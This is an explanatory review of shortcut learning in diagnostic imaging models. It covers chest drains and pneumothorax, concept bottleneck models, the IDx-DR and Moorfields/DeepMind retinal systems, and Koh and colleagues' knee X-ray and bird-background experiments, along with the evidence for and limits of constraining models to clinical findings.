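# Restricting diagnostic AI models to clinically defined features: methods, evidence and limits

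## Shortcuts in diagnostic models and the ways knowledge can restrict them

A diagnostic imaging model is a neural network that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and returns a score for one or more diseases. Developers usually train it on thousands of images, each labeled with whether the patient had the disease. Training adjusts the network's weights only to make its scores match the labels as closely as possible, so the network can learn to use anything in the image that improves the match.

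A diagnostic model can match its training labels more closely by using a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease and fails when the setting changes. The variable behind the shortcut is the *confounder*, such as the hospital that took the picture, the position of the patient, or the presence of a ruler next to a mole. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) collects examples from across medical imaging. Many are traces of medical care, such as the ink that a dermatologist draws round a suspicious mole or the measuring marks on an ultrasound image. Hospitals also differ in their scanners and in how ill their patients are, so the overall style of an image can predict disease. For example, images from a specialised cancer hospital show more tumours than images from a community hospital.

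Lin and colleagues distinguish shortcut learning from overfitting. An overfitted model has learned random noise in its training images, so it usually performs worse on new images from the same hospital. A shortcut is a real pattern in that hospital's data that also appears in the new images, so testing on them is unlikely to reveal it.

One proposed remedy for shortcuts is to build clinical knowledge into the model. The network must first identify findings that a doctor would recognise, and a second, simpler part then makes the diagnosis from those findings alone. How well this protects against shortcuts depends on what the knowledge restricts. Chest drains are a useful test case because several groups have measured their effect.

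### How a chest drain becomes a sign of disease

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. A drain on an X-ray therefore indicates that the patient has already been diagnosed. It predicts the pneumothorax label very well, but it can't help a model detect the condition in patients who haven't yet been diagnosed.

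Training favours the drain because it is common and easy to see. A small untreated pneumothorax may show only as a faint edge, which radiologists often miss. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the current error, and relying on the drain reduces it quickly. Once the network classifies the images with drains correctly, only the minority of pneumothorax images without drains do much to shift the weights towards detecting the faint edge.

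Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, describe the same process statistically. Unconstrained training tends to produce scores that match the true frequency of disease within each group of images that the network can tell apart. If G records whether a drain is present, Y the disease and R the model's score, then

P(Y = 1 | G = g, R = r) = r for each group g.

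In the training data, 75% of the images with pneumothorax contained a drain, compared with 25% of the images without it. If there are equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, pneumothorax is three times as common with a drain as without one. A network whose scores match those frequencies must start from a higher score when an image shows a drain. That higher starting score is correct for the training data, so more training of the same kind does not remove it.

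Later papers cite the figures from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of an existing network for ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest films from 30,805 patients, and found that pneumothoraces without a chest drain were unusually common among the missed cases. The radiologist then labelled the test set for drains and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax images. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without. Its positive predictions were correct 90% of the time with drains and 60% without.

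A gap like this does not prove that the network relies on drains. In the longer conference version of the study, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) point out that untreated cases are also harder to see, which may exaggerate the difference. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence because it includes images without pneumothorax. It reports that a model's confidence in pneumothorax was higher when a drain was present, in both positive and negative images, and the subtlety of untreated cases cannot explain the increase in negative images. The labels, which software extracted from radiologists' reports, are a further complication. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some positive labels belong to images taken after treatment, and in some of these the drain may be the clearest remaining sign of the labelled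 condition.

### Newer models

The original network was a convolutional classifier of a type now several years old. Many newer systems learn from both images and text. CLIP-type models, for instance, learn to match X-rays with their reports, and can then classify an image by comparing it with a short phrase. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six of these models on pneumothorax with and without drains. Five scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher with drains on an adjusted precision–recall measure suited to rare diseases. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, showed no such gap, but this is not evidence of robustness because it performed at about chance level on pneumothorax in another dataset.

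Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined one of the five, MedCLIP, layer by layer in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They froze its image encoder, attached 17 small classifiers at successive depths and trained only those. At the final layer, AUROC was only slightly higher with drains (0.840) than without (0.812). They infer a shortcut from confidence, which they define as the distance of a prediction from 0.5. Confidence stayed low through the early layers and diverged between groups from the thirteenth block on. Among healthy patients, it ended higher for those with a drain. Earlier experiments with artificial marks had shown the same late rise for cues confined to one spot.

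This evidence is suggestive at best. Distance from 0.5 does not show which way a prediction leans, so a confident score on a healthy patient with a drain could be a confident prediction that the disease is absent. The drain labels for healthy patients also came from another network, and when the group inspected five images by eye, three labelled "no drain" contained one.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding shortcuts without specifying them in advance. Large multimodal models take images and text and answer in text. A separate image–text model first rates a set of images against about 20,000 words. For each word, the method then finds a direction in the target model's internal activations that tracks those ratings, and measures how much a small move in that direction changes the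 probability of an answer such as "malignant". On artificial data with a cue whose correlation reversed between training and testing, the method identified the direction of the cue's effect correctly 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that used only correlations between cue and output.

On skin images, "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) were among the words that raised the probability of malignancy. The images that activated these words most strongly showed the blue and purple ink dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy, not tattoos or bleeds. When Janizek and colleagues drew such marks on artificial images of plain skin, the model's probability of "malignant" rose. Including worked examples in the prompt removed the effect for lighter skin but not for darker skin. On chest X-rays, the word "wiring" ranked high and corresponded to pacemaker wires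 and heart-monitor leads, but nobody confirmed this by editing images. All the models were from OpenFlamingo, an open model family from 2023. The method needs access to a model's internals, so it cannot be used on commercial systems available only through an interface.

### Diagnosing from named findings

The mislabelled ink matters for any model that is supposed to reason through findings, because it shows a human-readable name attached to something else. The standard design of that sort is the *concept bottleneck model*. A *concept* here is a named clinical finding, and the model has the form

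ŷ = f(g(x)).

The *concept detector* g is a neural network that takes the image x and returns one score per concept. The *diagnosis layer* f takes those scores and returns the diagnosis ŷ. In the simplest version, f computes a weighted sum of the concept scores, w₁c₁ + … + w_Kc_K + b, and converts it into a probability. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers on these models, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) state the assumption behind the design as y ⊥ x | c, which means that the image x provides no further information about the label y once the concepts c are known.

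For pneumothorax, the concepts might be "visible edge of the lung" and "no lung markings beyond that edge". A doctor can read both scores, see how much each contributed, and overwrite a wrong one to get a corrected diagnosis without retraining the model. If the list of concepts omits something the label depends on, accuracy falls, or the scores come to encode the missing information as well, a problem known as leakage. Developers can train g and f together, in sequence or separately, and the choice affects how well the bottleneck restricts the model to the listed concepts.

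The drain can still influence the diagnosis. The list has no concept called "drain", so f cannot give it a weight, but g is still a neural network trained on images and labels, and the labels now describe findings. If most training images with a visible lung edge also contain a drain, g can score "visible edge of the lung" partly from the drain. The diagnosis layer then applies a sound medical rule to a score that partly reflects the drain. The formula by itself shows how the model gets from findings to a diagnosis, but not how it gets from the image to the findings.

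### Where knowledge can enter

Clinical knowledge can determine which concepts a model uses. An expert lists them, and the diagnosis layer can use no others. Knab and colleagues call this choice concept semantics and distinguish it from concept grounding, which is the detection of those concepts in data. A well-chosen list settles the semantics but does little for the grounding, which depends on the images and labels from which g learns.

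Designers can also use clinical knowledge to fix how concepts combine into a diagnosis, by writing logical rules or a decision tree, or by preventing a weight from taking the wrong sign. Some skin-lesion classifiers also define the artefact as a concept so that a rule can exclude it. This combining step is the part of a model that most resembles a textbook and that clinicians find easiest to challenge, but it takes the concept scores as given.

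The remaining option is to limit *which image regions the model may use*, which constrains the link from image to finding. An expert draws a box or an outline around the relevant anatomy in each training image, which takes a lot of work, and training penalises the model for relying on anything outside it. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes two detectors that learned from boxes around the pneumothorax. Both reached an AUROC above 0.94, but the study excluded every image with a chest drain, so the results don't show whether the boxes would have kept the detectors from relying on drains.

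Limiting a model to marked regions may not be enough. This works well against a hospital's letter marker in the corner of the film, but a chest drain ends in the space where the air collects, so a box around the pneumothorax will often include part of the tube. In a comparison by Kina and Petersen, a method that uses such regions did worse than a simple statistical correction.

### Why accuracy and a plausible explanation do not suffice

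Developers normally report accuracy on a held-back part of their dataset. Those images come from the same hospitals and routines as the training images, so they contain the same shortcuts in the same proportions. Drains appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax test images, so the overall score of 0.87 mostly reflected patients who were already being treated. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues worry that a regulator could approve a model based on such a score, and that the model would fail the patients for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous. A concept bottleneck model can score just as well on such data by relying on shortcuts.

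Explanations have a different weakness. A saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced an output, can show that a model relied on the upper left lung, but not whether it used the lung edge or the tube across it. Saliency maps also have trouble with cues that have no location, such as overall brightness. A concept bottleneck model's explanation is an exact account of the arithmetic in f. If it lists "visible edge of the lung: 0.9" as the main reason for a diagnosis, that was the main reason, but the explanation doesn't show what in the image produced the 0.9. A doctor can therefore use it to check whether the rule makes medical sense, but not whether the detector responded to the lung edge.

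### Tests that could show a constraint works

**Reversing the confounder** means testing a model on images that pair cue and disease the opposite way from training, so that every pneumothorax patient lacks a drain and every healthy patient has one. Kina and Petersen did this with CheXpert, another public X-ray collection. An ordinary network scored an AUROC of 0.995 when drain and disease went together and 0.226 when they were reversed. In the reversed set, it ranked the healthy patient with a drain above the sick patient without one in roughly three of four pairs. They then rescaled the scores separately for images with and without drains, without changing the network, and both AUROCs came to 0.73. The network's features must therefore have already contained real evidence of disease, which the final step had overridden. The correction requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.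 The experiment used only 100 test images, and the drain labels came from a classifier, with only its confident answers kept.

Testing on reversed cases, where the cue points the wrong way, is the most direct available check on whether a knowledge-constrained model still follows the cue. Both scores need reporting, because a model that ignores both the drain and the disease will get 0.5 on each. The main limit is that somebody has to have thought of the cue. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about any sorting of test images by recorded attributes, which misses image properties that nobody recorded. Reversed cases can also be scarce. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) added an artificial noise pattern to eye images to create a controllable confounder, but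 this meant testing a cue that did not come from clinical practice.

A milder version of the test compares subgroups without reversing anything. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) compared subgroups for a commercial chest X-ray network, including one defined by the presence of a drain. They found no subgroup in which pneumothorax detection was inferior to the overall result, so a model can avoid this failure even without a bottleneck.

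**Testing at another hospital.** Scanner style and local habits differ between hospitals, so shortcuts that depend on them should stop working at a new one. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* notes that pneumonia detectors have varied substantially in performance between hospital systems. A good result at another hospital is useful in practice, but neither a good result nor a drop in performance shows clearly whether a model relies on shortcuts. Hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so a model that relies on them may still perform very well elsewhere. A drop may come from a different mix of patients or a different labelling practice.

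Researchers can test for shortcuts by masking the relevant region or by erasing a suspected cue. If a model can still diagnose lung disease when the lungs are blanked out, the rest of the image must contain enough information to predict the label. Sourget and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which chest X-ray models did this. A model might still use the lungs when they are visible, so it is useful to also try removing the cue and leaving the anatomy intact. Lin and colleagues digitally removed text and measuring marks from fetal ultrasound images and had a model outline the same organs again. Its overlap with the expert outline fell from 77% to 71% for the fetal head, and by smaller amounts for the other three views. Because the anatomy is identical before and after, case difficulty cannot explain the change. However, an edit may leave traces that themselves disrupt the model, and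 each edit tests only the cue it removes.

**Checking concepts against expert labels.** This is the only one of these tests that directly measures the link from image to finding. Radiologists mark each finding on a set of images, and the tester compares their marks with the concept scores one finding at a time. Poor agreement shows that the diagnosis layer is not using the finding named on the label. Good agreement is weaker evidence, because on ordinary hospital data a detector that responds to drains will agree with the experts about the lung edge most of the time, since the two usually appear together. The comparison is more informative on images where one appears without the other, such as those in a reversed-confounder test set.

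## Retinal systems that detect lesions or tissue layers first

Two retinal systems published in 2018 separate findings from diagnosis in this way. IDx-DR looks for individual lesions in photographs of the back of the eye. The other, from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and the AI company DeepMind, labels the type of tissue at every point in a three-dimensional scan before it suggests how urgently the patient needs a specialist. In both systems a trained algorithm combines the findings, so clinical knowledge is used mostly to define them.

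### Lesion detectors in IDx-DR

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. Its signs include microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessel walls), haemorrhages, and exudates (fatty deposits that leak from the vessels). Early treatment can save sight, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. IDx-DR is an AI system that lets primary care clinics do the examination and get a result without a doctor reading the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes its design and the trial that led to its authorisation.

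An operator takes four photographs, two of each eye. One algorithm checks their focus, exposure and field of view, and prompts the operator to retake them if they are inadequate. The diagnostic algorithm then runs a separate detector for each kind of lesion. Most are convolutional networks, but the microaneurysm detector uses an older technique based on a bank of image features at several scales. The developers trained each detector independently, using more than a million small patches of retinal images in total. A separately trained algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into a single result indicating whether the patient has more than mild disease.

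This is close to a concept bottleneck model whose concept detectors and diagnosis layer are trained separately. Separate training matters because each detector is trained only to find its lesion, not to predict the diagnosis. Using patches probably helps too, because a mark in the corner of a photograph can't influence a detector that receives only a patch from somewhere else. But the camera's colour, sharpness and brightness are present in every patch, so the design protects much less against those.

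### The pivotal trial

Between January and July 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites in the United States. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same eyes. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, a long-standing reference laboratory for such trials, graded them on a standard severity scale without knowing the system's results. For the main comparison, a patient counted as diseased if the photographs of either eye showed significant swelling near the centre of the retina or more than mild retinopathy. IDx funded the trial, but an outside company held the locked software until the data were final.

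Both the system and the readers produced a result for 819 patients, of whom 198 had the disease. The system flagged 173 of the 198 and cleared 556 of the other 621. Abràmoff and colleagues report a sensitivity (the share of diseased patients flagged) of 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 81.8% to 91.2%. They report a specificity (the share of the other patients cleared) of 90.7%, after correcting for the deliberate recruitment of extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. They say both results exceeded their targets, which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. However, the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, and the formal statistical test used lower thresholds of 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity.

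An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. The experts for that dataset had graded the same photographs the system received, whereas the Wisconsin readers had better images covering more than twice as much of the retina. Abràmoff and colleagues list this difference among the likely reasons for the drop in sensitivity.

Laser treatment for retinopathy leaves scars on the retina, and a network could use them to identify people who already have a diagnosis, much as it could use a chest drain to identify patients already treated for pneumothorax. The trial excluded anyone with previous laser treatment, eye injections or retinal surgery, so treated patients can't have raised the measured sensitivity as they raised the AUROC for pneumothorax.

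The trial provides less evidence about different cameras, because every site used the same camera model. The lack of a significant difference in accuracy between sites shows only that the system worked with different operators and patients. Accuracy also did not differ significantly by sex, race or ethnicity. The developers had argued that it shouldn't, because the lesions of retinopathy are the same in all ethnic groups. The trial is consistent with that argument, but with only 198 diseased patients it could have missed a moderate difference. It also had no image-to-label network for comparison, so it can't show that the lesion detectors were the reason for the consistent accuracy.

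Some errors do appear to come from the detectors. Specificity was higher in patients over 65, and Abràmoff and colleagues think this is probably because a membrane on the inner surface of the retina is often highly reflective in younger people. A detector can mistake the reflections for exudates, and the combining algorithm can't correct the resulting high exudate score. The system also flagged 13 of the 26 patients who had drusen (deposits under the retina that are common with age) or a thinning of the retina's pigment layer. Some of the 13 may also have had retinopathy, so they can't all be counted as false alarms.

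The system may mistake the reflection for an exudate because the two look alike, rather than because it learned a shortcut. In either case, the error would occur when the system identifies findings in the image.

The US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, making it the first AI system in any field of medicine that could diagnose without a clinician also interpreting the image. It is now called LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (2023), which examines how different kinds of practice have adopted it. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) cites a manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics using the system. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, which is hard to assess in routine use because patients whom the system clears would not normally have a reference examination that could reveal a missed case.

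A newer version, LumineticsGo, works with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes a manufacturer-funded study of this version at eight primary care sites in 2023. The new camera changes the input to every lesion detector, so the accuracy measured in 2017 may not apply to this version.

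### Adversarial images and natural shortcuts

Abràmoff and colleagues argue that lesion detectors also make a system more robust than a network that diagnoses directly from the image, because the detectors are partly redundant. If a small change to the image makes the detector for haemorrhages miss one, the exudate and microaneurysm detectors may still respond, and the diagnosis can stay the same. The group calls the design "physiologically plausible" because the human visual cortex also has separate regions for different kinds of object. The redundancy argument can be tested, but the resemblance to the cortex is not in itself evidence of robustness.

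The test they cite uses adversarial images. An attacker makes one by taking an image that a network classifies correctly and slightly changing the intensity of some pixels to push the network towards a wrong answer, while leaving the overall picture the same. In *Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images*, Shah, Lynch and colleagues (2018) made such images from photographs of eyes with retinopathy serious enough to refer. They found that image-to-label networks were significantly more susceptible than systems built from lesion detectors, although both kinds had performed equally well on ordinary photographs. A year earlier, several of the same researchers had presented a conference abstract on failures of image-to-label networks, *Catastrophic Failure in Image-Based Convolutional Neural Network Algorithms for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* (Lynch, Shah and colleagues, 2017).

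The 2018 study is relevant evidence about deliberate tampering, though three of its nine researchers worked for IDx. How strong the evidence is depends on the design of the attack, because alterations that fool one network often have less effect on another. A fair comparison needs an attack aimed at each system, including one aimed at all the lesion detectors together.

The experiment is much less relevant to natural shortcuts. Adversarial alterations almost never arise by accident and, unlike shortcuts, they don't need to have predicted anything in the training data. A network could therefore resist them and still rely on the image style of one clinic's camera.

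Redundancy may also fail against a cue such as a colour cast, which affects the whole photograph and could shift every detector's score in the same direction. It helps when a disturbance affects only one detector. Shah and colleagues altered only images of diseased eyes, which tests whether a system misses disease but not whether a cue causes false positives, as a chest drain can by raising the scores of healthy patients.

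### A tissue map between scan and referral

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes the Moorfields and DeepMind system, which reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans. These scans use reflected near-infrared light to show the layers of the retina in three dimensions. The system is designed to sort patients into the four levels of urgency used at Moorfields: urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation only.

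A segmentation network takes the raw scan and gives every voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, one of 15 labels. Twelve labels mark parts of the eye or signs of disease, such as fluid within or beneath the retina. The other three mark image artefacts, such as the gap left by a blink. Eye specialists outlined tissue in 877 scans to make the training examples. They outlined only about three of the 128 slices in each scan, which let them cover more patients with the same amount of work.

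A separate classification network receives only the tissue map and returns a referral level and probabilities for several diagnoses. De Fauw and colleagues trained it on the maps of 14,884 scans with known referral decisions. They trained five copies of each network and averaged the 25 predictions for each patient.

The system is again structured like a concept bottleneck, with a map instead of a list of scores. A deep network makes the diagnosis from the map, so a clinician can inspect the map but can't see directly how much a given pocket of fluid contributed to the referral. The exceptions are drusen and epiretinal membrane, a thin layer of scar-like tissue on the retina, which are scored directly from their volume in the map. Their AUROCs were 0.974 and 0.966, the lowest of the ten diagnoses tested but still high.

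The segmentation map removes much of the information about the scanner. It keeps one label per voxel and discards the original brightness and texture, so the grain of an image can't reach the classification network directly. The grain could still influence the labels, because the segmentation network processes nine slices at a time and each label can depend on anything in those slices. The network could therefore learn to label a doubtful area as fluid because of something elsewhere in the image. A detector that receives only a small patch has less opportunity to do this.

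Removing texture can also discard useful information. De Fauw and colleagues note that their map may not suit tasks that depend on features it leaves out, such as signs of inflammation. *The Classification of Common Macular Diseases Using Deep Learning* (2023) compared two ways of segmenting OCT images before classification. One replaced each layer with a flat colour, and the other marked the boundaries between layers. Marking the boundaries gave better results, possibly because the classifier could still learn from the texture of each layer. But keeping the texture also leaves a *side channel*, a path by which image information, potentially including scanner style, can reach the diagnosis without passing through the named findings.

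De Fauw and colleagues tested their system on 997 new patients, taking the correct referral from each patient's later records. The system chose the wrong referral for 5.5% of them. The two best of eight human experts were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8% when they had only the scan. The system never assigned an urgent patient to observation only. As in the IDx-DR trial, the system is unlikely to have inferred the correct referral from signs of treatment, because for urgent and semi-urgent cases the researchers used only scans from before treatment began.

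They also trained a network to predict the referral directly from the raw scan, and its error rate was also 5.5%. They take this as support for the two-stage design, since the map has practical benefits and doesn't measurably reduce accuracy. The equal error rates don't show whether the map protects against shortcuts, because the test scans came from the same hospital and type of scanner as the training scans.

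### Changing the scanner

All the training scans up to this point came from one type of scanner, made by Topcon. De Fauw and colleagues next ran the unchanged system on scans from Heidelberg Engineering's Spectralis, which produces images with higher contrast and shows the tissue beneath the retina more clearly. The segmentation network labelled some of the unfamiliar structures in this tissue as extra retinal layers, and the system chose the wrong referral level for nearly half of the patients.

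The researchers then had specialists outline tissue in 152 Spectralis scans and retrained the segmentation network on these and the original 877, but left the classification network unchanged. They also ran a small trial of the same procedure on a third scanner, Carl Zeiss Meditec's Cirrus.

| Scanner | Test set | Error with original segmentation network | New scans outlined | Error after retraining it |
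|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topcon | 997 | 5.5% | – | – |
| Spectralis | 116 | 46.6% | 152 | 3.4% |
| Cirrus | 61 | 16.4% | 6 | 9.8% |

The recovery on the Spectralis is strong evidence that the fault lay in the segmentation network. The classification network was never trained on maps from this scanner, but it worked well once the maps were correct. It could still apply what it had learned about disease from almost 15,000 Topcon scans. Repairing a network that goes straight from scan to referral would normally require new scans with known referral decisions, which take longer to collect because someone has to follow up each patient's records.

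The exact error rates are less certain. The 3.4% rate comes from four errors in 116 patients, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%. The improvement on the Cirrus is a difference of about four patients.

Besides retraining the segmentation network, De Fauw and colleagues gave it a separate entry branch for each scanner, so that it could compensate early on for differences in appearance. They used no referral decisions from the Spectralis for training, but they used another 112 Spectralis scans to help choose some of the network's settings, and their list of datasets records referral decisions for those scans. DeepMind told the public that the technology could easily be applied to different types of eye scanner. That is fair if "easily" allows for a modest amount of new outlining by specialists, but a hospital that connected a Spectralis without this adaptation would have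 had a system that was wrong almost half the time. The system was not in clinical use at that stage, and WAEH's *Artificial intelligence as good as top experts at detecting eye diseases*, an announcement from an association of eye hospitals, listed clinical trials and regulatory approval as the next steps.

The two-stage design therefore made the failure easier to locate and repair, but did not prevent it. The experiment can't show whether the design reduced the failure, because De Fauw and colleagues report results for the direct scan-to-referral network only on Topcon scans. That network might have done better or worse than 46.6% on Spectralis scans.

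The tissue map made the failure visible. A clinician could have seen the extra layers, and the five copies of the segmentation network produced five very different maps of the same scan. De Fauw and colleagues suggest that such differences could serve as an automatic quality check. This check would probably work less well for a shortcut, because all five copies could learn the same one and produce similar wrong maps.

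Failing on a new scanner is a different problem from learning a shortcut. The segmentation network failed on the Spectralis because the images were unfamiliar. It can't have learned to treat the scanner as a sign of disease, because every scan in its original training set came from the same type of scanner. To test for a shortcut, researchers would have to plant one. They could train the system on scans from two scanners, with most of the urgent patients on one and most of the healthy patients on the other, and then test it with the pairing reversed. Neither De Fauw and colleagues nor Abràmoff and colleagues report a test with a planted confounder.

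There is some reason to expect the tissue map to help in such a test. A referral decision gives a network one label for a whole scan, and the type of scanner could predict that label well. Experts' outlines label every voxel, and the type of scanner doesn't reveal which voxels contain fluid, so a network that drew fluid based on the scanner would get many voxels wrong. The type of scanner could still influence the network's labels where the image is ambiguous. Such areas matter in practice, since the eight experts in the Moorfields study all agreed on only 63.5% of cases, even with the patients' notes.

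## Knee X-rays graded from named findings, and the pain those findings miss

Each of the two retinal systems is a two-stage model designed for one clinical problem. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the design and gave a general method for building it. A developer resizes one layer of an ordinary image network so that it has one unit per concept, then adds a term to the training loss that trains each unit to match the label for its concept. Koh and colleagues, who cite the Moorfields system as an earlier example, tried the method on knee X-rays and on photographs of birds. They used both datasets to measure accuracy and the effect of correcting concepts by hand, but tested resistance to a shortcut only on the bird photographs.

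### Ten findings from the Osteoarthritis Initiative

Osteoarthritis wears away the cartilage in a joint. The Osteoarthritis Initiative followed people who had the disease in their knees or were at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used its X-rays from five visits over four years, a total of 36,369 observations of single knees from 4,172 patients. They kept 1,295 of those patients out of training for the final test.

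Radiologists had graded each knee on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, a standard measure of severity that runs from 0 to 4. The initiative also had scores for 18 individual findings, and Koh and colleagues used ten of them as concepts. These were bone spurs and hardened bone, each at four places in the joint, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides. They left out the other eight, such as cysts and calcium deposits in the cartilage, which radiologists also accept as findings but which were absent from at least 95% of the training data. The network had too few examples to learn them, and including them made the predicted grades worse.

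The labels were also incomplete, because radiologists had scored findings other than joint-space narrowing only in participants who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work in entering zeros for everyone else. A zero for "bone spur" can therefore mean that a radiologist found no spur, or that nobody scored spurs because the patient's grades were low. In the second case, the concept label comes from the grade, which the concept is supposed to help predict. The zeros also made it almost impossible to distinguish grade 0 from grade 1 using the findings, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades and used a scale from 0 to 3.

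### Training the detector and the diagnosis layer

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the concept detector g and the diagnosis layer f. In the formulas below, xᵢ is an X-ray, cᵢⱼ is the recorded score for its j-th finding, and yᵢ is its grade. L_Y measures the error in a predicted grade and L_C the error in a predicted finding.

*Independent* training fits the two parts separately:

f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

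g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

The diagnosis layer learns only from the radiologists' scores, and receives the detector's scores for the first time when the finished model runs.

*Sequential* training fits g in the same way and then trains f on g's output:

f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ), with g fixed

This lets f adapt to the detector's weaknesses. If g scores bone spurs unreliably, f can rely on them less.

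*Joint* training fits both parts at once:

f and g minimise Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)]

λ sets how much the findings count relative to the grade. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows very large, it approaches the sequential version. An error in the grade changes the detector, g, only in joint training, so a concept score can drift away from its finding if that improves the grade. Joint training can therefore teach g a shortcut because it predicts the grade, whereas under the other two methods g learns a shortcut only if it predicts the recorded findings.

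On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues measured root mean square error, a typical size of error that gives extra weight to large mistakes. It was 0.418 of a grade for both sequential and joint training and 0.435 for independent training, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. The extra labels, rather than the bottleneck, probably account for most of the improvement, because a network that learned to predict the findings alongside the grade, without having to base the grade on them, had an error of 0.425. With the extra labels, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the patients' data also matched an ordinary network trained on all of it.

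Knee grading is a favourable case because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade. The concept scores differed from the radiologists' scores by about 0.53 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.68 for the best scores Koh and colleagues could recover from inside an ordinary network after training. But the test patients came from the same initiative, and Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious correlation could produce such agreement with the radiologists.

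### Correcting a finding by hand

Koh and colleagues also estimated how much a doctor could improve the grades by overwriting wrong concept scores, for example when a supposed bone spur is really an image artefact. They simulated this by replacing predicted scores with the recorded ones, starting with the finding whose correction had helped most on a separate set of patients. Correcting two findings reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

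The independent model had the lowest error when all ten scores were corrected, as expected, because its diagnosis layer had trained on the recorded scores. Without corrections, it did slightly worse than the other two. In a joint model with λ set very low, at 0.01, replacing the predicted scores with the recorded ones slightly increased the error, because the diagnosis layer had been fitted to scores that no longer meant what their clinical names implied. Corrections also helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced the small three-layer network they had used for f with a single linear layer, which is unfortunate because a linear formula is easier for a doctor to follow. They could not explain the difference.

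No doctor took part in the experiment, and Koh and colleagues say that careful human studies would be needed to show that a radiologist and a model do better together. The zeros may also have inflated the benefit. When the simulated doctor replaced a score with a zero for a feature nobody had assessed, that zero gave the diagnosis layer evidence that the patient's grades had always been low, which a real doctor could not have learned from the X-ray alone.

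A doctor who checks the right finding and notices the error can undo the effect of a shortcut for that patient by correcting the finding. The correction doesn't change the detector, which will make the same mistake on the next X-ray.

### Birds on the wrong backgrounds

The bird collection has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and Koh and colleagues used 112 attributes, such as wing colour, as concepts. To create a shortcut, they cut out the birds and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, each species had its own type of background, such as a forest path. In the test images, they shuffled the backgrounds so that a model relying on them would choose the wrong species.

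| Model | Species errors, original photographs | Species errors, shuffled backgrounds | Attribute errors, original | Attribute errors, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |

The bottleneck models made far fewer errors than the ordinary network on the shuffled backgrounds, but they still misclassified nearly half the birds. They had been less accurate than the ordinary network on the original photographs. Attribute errors roughly doubled, which suggests that the detectors had partly learned the backgrounds. The comparison between the two tests is not exact because the models were trained on different images for each.

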